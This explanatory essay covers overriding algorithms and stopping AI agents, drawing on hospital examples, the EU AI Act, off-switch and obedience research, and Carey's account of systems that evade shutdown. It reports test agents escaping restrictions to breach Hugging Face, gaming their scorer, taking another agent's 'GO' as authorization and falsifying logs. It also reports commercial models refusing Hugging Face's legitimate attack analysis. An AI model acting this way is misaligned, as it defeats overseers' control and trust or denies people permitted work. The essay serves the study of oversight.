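A hospital can check whether its doctors are right to override the algorithm by doing some of the biopsies they rejected. Suppose it offers the biopsy to a random one in ten of the overridden patients, and 40 accept. If 8 of them have cancer, the rate is 20%. With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%, but it is very unlikely to be the 2% that the doctor would expect from a poor algorithm. The sample has to be random because doctors who chose the patients themselves would pick the ones they were already worried about.

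Randomizing between following the algorithm and overriding it does the least harm when the decision is close. When an override looks better, following the algorithm loses the override's expected value, which is zero at the threshold. With Dr. Ortiz's stakes, a patient with a 10% chance of a wrong label would lose only 1 unit on average if a coin toss sent him home instead of admitting him. Mr. Novak, at 46%, would lose 40 units, and no hospital should decide his case by coin toss. Even in close cases, patients would have to consent.

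Audits should include outputs that nobody questioned. If a hospital checks only the overrides, it may find cases where staff wrongly distrusted the algorithm, but it will miss the errors that looked normal. Calling a random sample of the patients it sent home as low-risk would reveal some of these errors at little cost.

The evidence for audits is mostly indirect. The bail study and the Wisconsin trial both depended on random or nearly random assignment. Most workplaces lack this, so they have to introduce it themselves to learn whether any of these designs works.

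### What European law requires

Some organizations will have to let people override an algorithm even if they haven't measured the effects of overrides. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, lending and policing, and AI in certain products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside safety assessment.

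The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, watch for signs of malfunction and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to stop the system safely. In any situation, they must be free not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

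These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems used for tasks such as hiring and lending, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products. A hospital's pneumonia tool would probably fall under the later date if it counts as a medical device.

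Article 14 of the EU AI Act guarantees people the power to override an algorithm but sets no standard for how well they use it. A hospital could comply even if its reviewers made decisions less accurate, as long as the system let them understand and reject its output. Warning reviewers about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, might even make them reject more correct answers.

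### Can people do what oversight rules ask of them?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that most assume people can recognize and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although research suggests that they often can't. He thinks that governments may therefore adopt a faulty algorithm, expecting a person to catch its errors, and that front-line workers may be blamed for failures they had little chance of preventing.

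Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require the agency to justify that decision, show evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review.

Much of the evidence described earlier, including the results for most of the bail judges, supports his premise. Discretion can also make decisions less fair. Lee and colleagues cite Albright's finding that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation and impose harsher bail conditions when the defendant was Black than when a comparable defendant was white.

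The same review includes a more encouraging result from a trial at Georgia State University, where researchers estimated that college advisers had plausibly used information the algorithm lacked in about two-thirds of their interventions. If overrides were abolished, advisers could no longer act on such information, and the hotline workers could no longer correct scores based on bad data. Without an override, Mr. Novak would have gone home. Someone must also have the authority to depart from the algorithm when the law or a patient's refusal requires it.

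These are good reasons to keep the power to override, but they don't answer Green's objection to relying on it for safety. A hospital can let Dr. Ortiz override the algorithm without assuming that she will catch its errors. Before the hospital counts her as a safeguard, it should show her a mix of right and wrong labels under ordinary working conditions, then measure how many wrong labels she catches and how many right ones she rejects. If she catches few of the errors, the hospital needs to improve the algorithm, give her better information or stop using the algorithm for those patients.

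## Does the case for restraint apply to AI systems that act on their own?

The pneumonia algorithm only labels Mr. Novak, and Dr. Ortiz decides what to do. An AI agent, which is usually built on a language model, works toward a goal by planning and taking steps such as running software or sending messages, often without anyone approving each one. If a step looks wrong, a person may have little time to decide whether to stop it.

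### Rejecting a claim and stopping an action

Suppose an agent that manages a company's files reports that 40,000 of them are useless duplicates, and the office manager finds this hard to believe. If she dismisses a true report, the company keeps paying for storage it doesn't need, but she can change her mind next week. If the agent then starts deleting the files, she can stop it to keep them while somebody checks a sample, without claiming that the report is false.

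She can therefore think the agent is probably right and still stop it. If losing important files would be 50 times as bad as a needless delay, then under the override threshold derived earlier, she should stop the deletion whenever the chance of an error is above about 2%.

The case for accepting surprising outputs rests on the assumptions that the algorithm has a measured record, that people know what it is designed to achieve, and that they can correct its errors. These assumptions are all less likely to hold for an AI agent.

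An agent's task can take hundreds of steps, and each step changes the situation for the next, so testers can try only a tiny share of the situations the agent might reach. Even an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

A mismatch between the system's goals and the user's also matters more when the system acts on its own. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who is choosing among three routes. Alone, she picks the best route 90% of the time and mistakes the second best for it the other 10%. An app that ranked the routes as she does would show her the best two, and she would still be wrong 10% of the time. An app with different preferences that showed her the best and the worst would let her choose correctly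 every time. But this works only because Alice makes the final choice, and if the app drove the car, she might end up on the worst route.

A wrong prediction usually does harm only after someone acts on it, while an agent's mistake can do harm before anyone notices and corrects it. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes a 2026 test in which an agent made by the AI company Anthropic published a harmful software package. The package was publicly available for only about an hour but ran on 15 real systems in that time.

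### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot designed to benefit a person should let her switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the robot off. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If she always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. If she errs at rate e, she blocks that share of the good actions and allows that share of the bad ones. Waiting is then worth

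0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. The table repeats the calculation for robots with better reasons to think that the action is good.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect overseer | Waiting for one who errs 10% of the time | Waiting is better if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% of the time |
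| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% of the time |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% of the time |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should wait for the overseer's decision if the overseer is wrong less often than the robot would be by going ahead. The same reasoning supports a person deferring to a more accurate algorithm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes. Her decision is valuable because, unlike a power cut, it carries information about whether the action is good. If she pressed the switch at random, e would be 0.5 and waiting would be worth only 1, so the robot should act at once.

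Real overseers fall between these extremes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. They assume that other overseers make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of their formula, a person errs 12% of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, but 45% of the time when it is worth +1 or −1.

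People under pressure may make their worst mistakes when the stakes are highest. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot should do for any pattern of human error, and describes the original assumptions about beliefs and errors as typically unrealistic.

The game also leaves out other ways for the robot to learn what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot had other ways to learn this, it might have a reason to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

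### Should a robot ever disobey?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the question from off switches to orders in general. In the paper's model, a person gives an order at every step, and the robot can follow it or do something else. The person knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot uses her orders so far to estimate what she wants.

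"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that if a robot's model of a person is correct, making the best use of its estimate of what she wants serves her on average at least as well as always obeying her, and better unless she never gives a wrong order. A robot that always obeys can't do better than the orders it receives. In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, the robot disobeyed more as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. Error-prone people eventually gained the most from the robot's disobedience, although it took longer to learn what they wanted.

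This is a serious argument against demanding total obedience, but it depends on the robot having the right model. Suppose a woman orders her cleaning robot to use its slow program because the fast one wakes the baby. The robot uses a model in which people want clean floors as quickly as possible and noise doesn't matter, so it will treat her order as a mistake and use the fast program. She knows something the robot doesn't, and the robot is making the same error as a reviewer who rejects every surprising result.

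In further simulations, robots whose models left out some of the things people cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than those that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models with too many features rather than too few, and conclude that for now designers should "err on the side of obedience".

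One proposed safeguard is a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and compares the orders with what its model would have led it to do. If the two often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying.

### When the robot's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single programming error can defeat these arguments. In its example, a safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, which would make the system value the −50 outcome at +54.

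The faulty system always takes the risky action, because by its own figures both possible outcomes beat the safe action. There is a 5% chance that the system is faulty and the outcome is −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average result is negative however well the person gives orders.

An off switch doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey it. An order to shut down should be evidence that the risky action is bad, but the faulty system's figures include no bad outcome, so the order can't change its estimate of that action. If the programmers build in a shutdown that the system can't refuse, the person can order the safe action and switch the system off if it disobeys. This is worth 1 in the 90% of cases where the system works and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average.

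Even a built-in shutdown switch fails if the system can avoid the situation in which the switch works. Carey considers rewarding the system for accepting shutdown, but a large reward would make a properly working system shut down too. If the reward exactly matches the system's expected loss from shutdown, the system will still avoid the switch whenever doing so brings even a tiny benefit.

Carey also shows how the trial period can fail. Suppose an error makes the system treat "shut down" and "carry on" as the same action. It will predict every order correctly during the trial, pass its own check, and afterward carry on whenever it should shut down. He recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is full of errors.

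Carey built his example to make a point, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. But the theorem about the off switch assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct, and people most need the switch when those beliefs are wrong.

For the same reason, a system's own confidence can't settle whether it should act or wait for its overseer. Suppose a good action gains 10, a bad one loses 10, and a blocked one is worth 0. A robot is 95% sure that each of its actions is good, but only 60% of them are, and its overseer errs 20% of the time. By the robot's figures, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 7.5, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 4. Asking the robot how reliable its 95% is would only produce another output from the same faulty model. Someone has to compare its past confidence with actual results under similar conditions, which again requires a measured record.

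Making the robot less confident is also only a partial solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that although an overconfident robot will be hard to correct, one with too little confidence will be ineffective. The loss of effectiveness is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### What a pause costs

In the first version of the off-switch example, permanently refusing the action is worth 0. It avoids the 40% chance of losing 10, but also gives up the 60% chance of gaining 10. Pausing for a perfect check is worth 5, after subtracting 1 for the delay. Permanently refusing a good action loses everything it would have achieved, rather than just the value lost to a delay.

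Like the checks described earlier, a pause is less useful if the overseer makes mistakes. If nobody ever does the check, pausing has the same effect as refusing permanently.

A pause is also worth less when people can undo the action. If undoing a bad action reduces the loss from 10 to 1, acting at once is worth 5.6, and even a perfect check adds only 0.4. The office manager could let the agent move the duplicates to a folder where they stay for 30 days, and object only to permanent deletion.

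Stopping is sometimes more dangerous than continuing, as when a self-driving car stops dead in the fast lane or a surgical robot freezes halfway through a cut. Designers of such systems have to provide safe places to stop and train overseers to use them. If a delay reduced the payoff by 5, waiting even for a perfect overseer would be worth only 1, compared with 2 for acting at once.

### The breach of Hugging Face

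In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the agents could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to have no access to the internet and, in this test, no contact with one another. Without direction from any person, they got around both restrictions, then entered parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

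Investigators from two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

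The agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, but OpenAI's version did not. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, so they had nothing to gain from the attack.

Confidence and approval were poor safeguards here. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined it. According to OpenAI, one agent held back for this reason until another agent posted the word "GO", which it treated as authorization. A message from another agent in the same test isn't human oversight, whatever its wording. Some agents refused to take part.

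No one could have predicted this behavior from the test's scores, because they recorded only whether an agent got the answer. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. An agent's successes on the other 700 would have been weak evidence of how it would behave when it couldn't succeed.

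OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it also means that an agent's record in one setup may not apply in another.

Even the logs people would use to compile a record were not entirely reliable. METR examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of them. All the cases it noticed were small tests, but more extensive falsification would have been harder to detect.

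These figures don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators mostly studied those that had found the message board, over about a week. They did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how the behavior had arisen in training. They also had to rely on AI to read most of the transcripts.

Later reports suggest that this was not the only breach. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that OpenAI models in training had entered several Australian government websites without permission in June. One model was supposed to find out how much the state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. When it couldn't find the figures, it gained access to private parts of a statistics service and copied internal files. Unlike the July agents, it had not been given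 a hacking task.

In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. No court has tested these allegations, and the larger figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks.

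### Stopping in practice

OpenAI had chances to stop the July agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it didn't know how significant the messages were. Staff repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

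Surprise alone would have justified pausing the tests at that point, even without proof that the messages were dangerous. A pause of a few days would only have delayed some results.

OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But such a rule works only if people follow it in time. California's complaint alleges that on September 20 OpenAI detected within minutes that another agent was outside its restrictions, yet the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened.

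Pauses and automatic refusals have caused problems too. After the breach, OpenAI suspended some training of its latest models, and it says the pause caused significant expense and delay. SMARTmania reports that when Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to help analyze the attack, their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face eventually used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own computers.

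None of this is evidence that predictive models are less accurate than their records suggest. The pneumonia algorithm can give Mr. Novak the wrong label, but it can't break into another hospital's computers to improve its score. Whether people need a way to stop a system depends on the power they give it, not on how advanced it is. If the hospital let the same algorithm discharge patients automatically, the hospital would need a way to stop a discharge before the patient left. Shutting down an agent also doesn't show that its claims are wrong. If OpenAI shut down an agent for breaking into a website, mathematicians could still check a proof the agent had written, and the proof might be correct.
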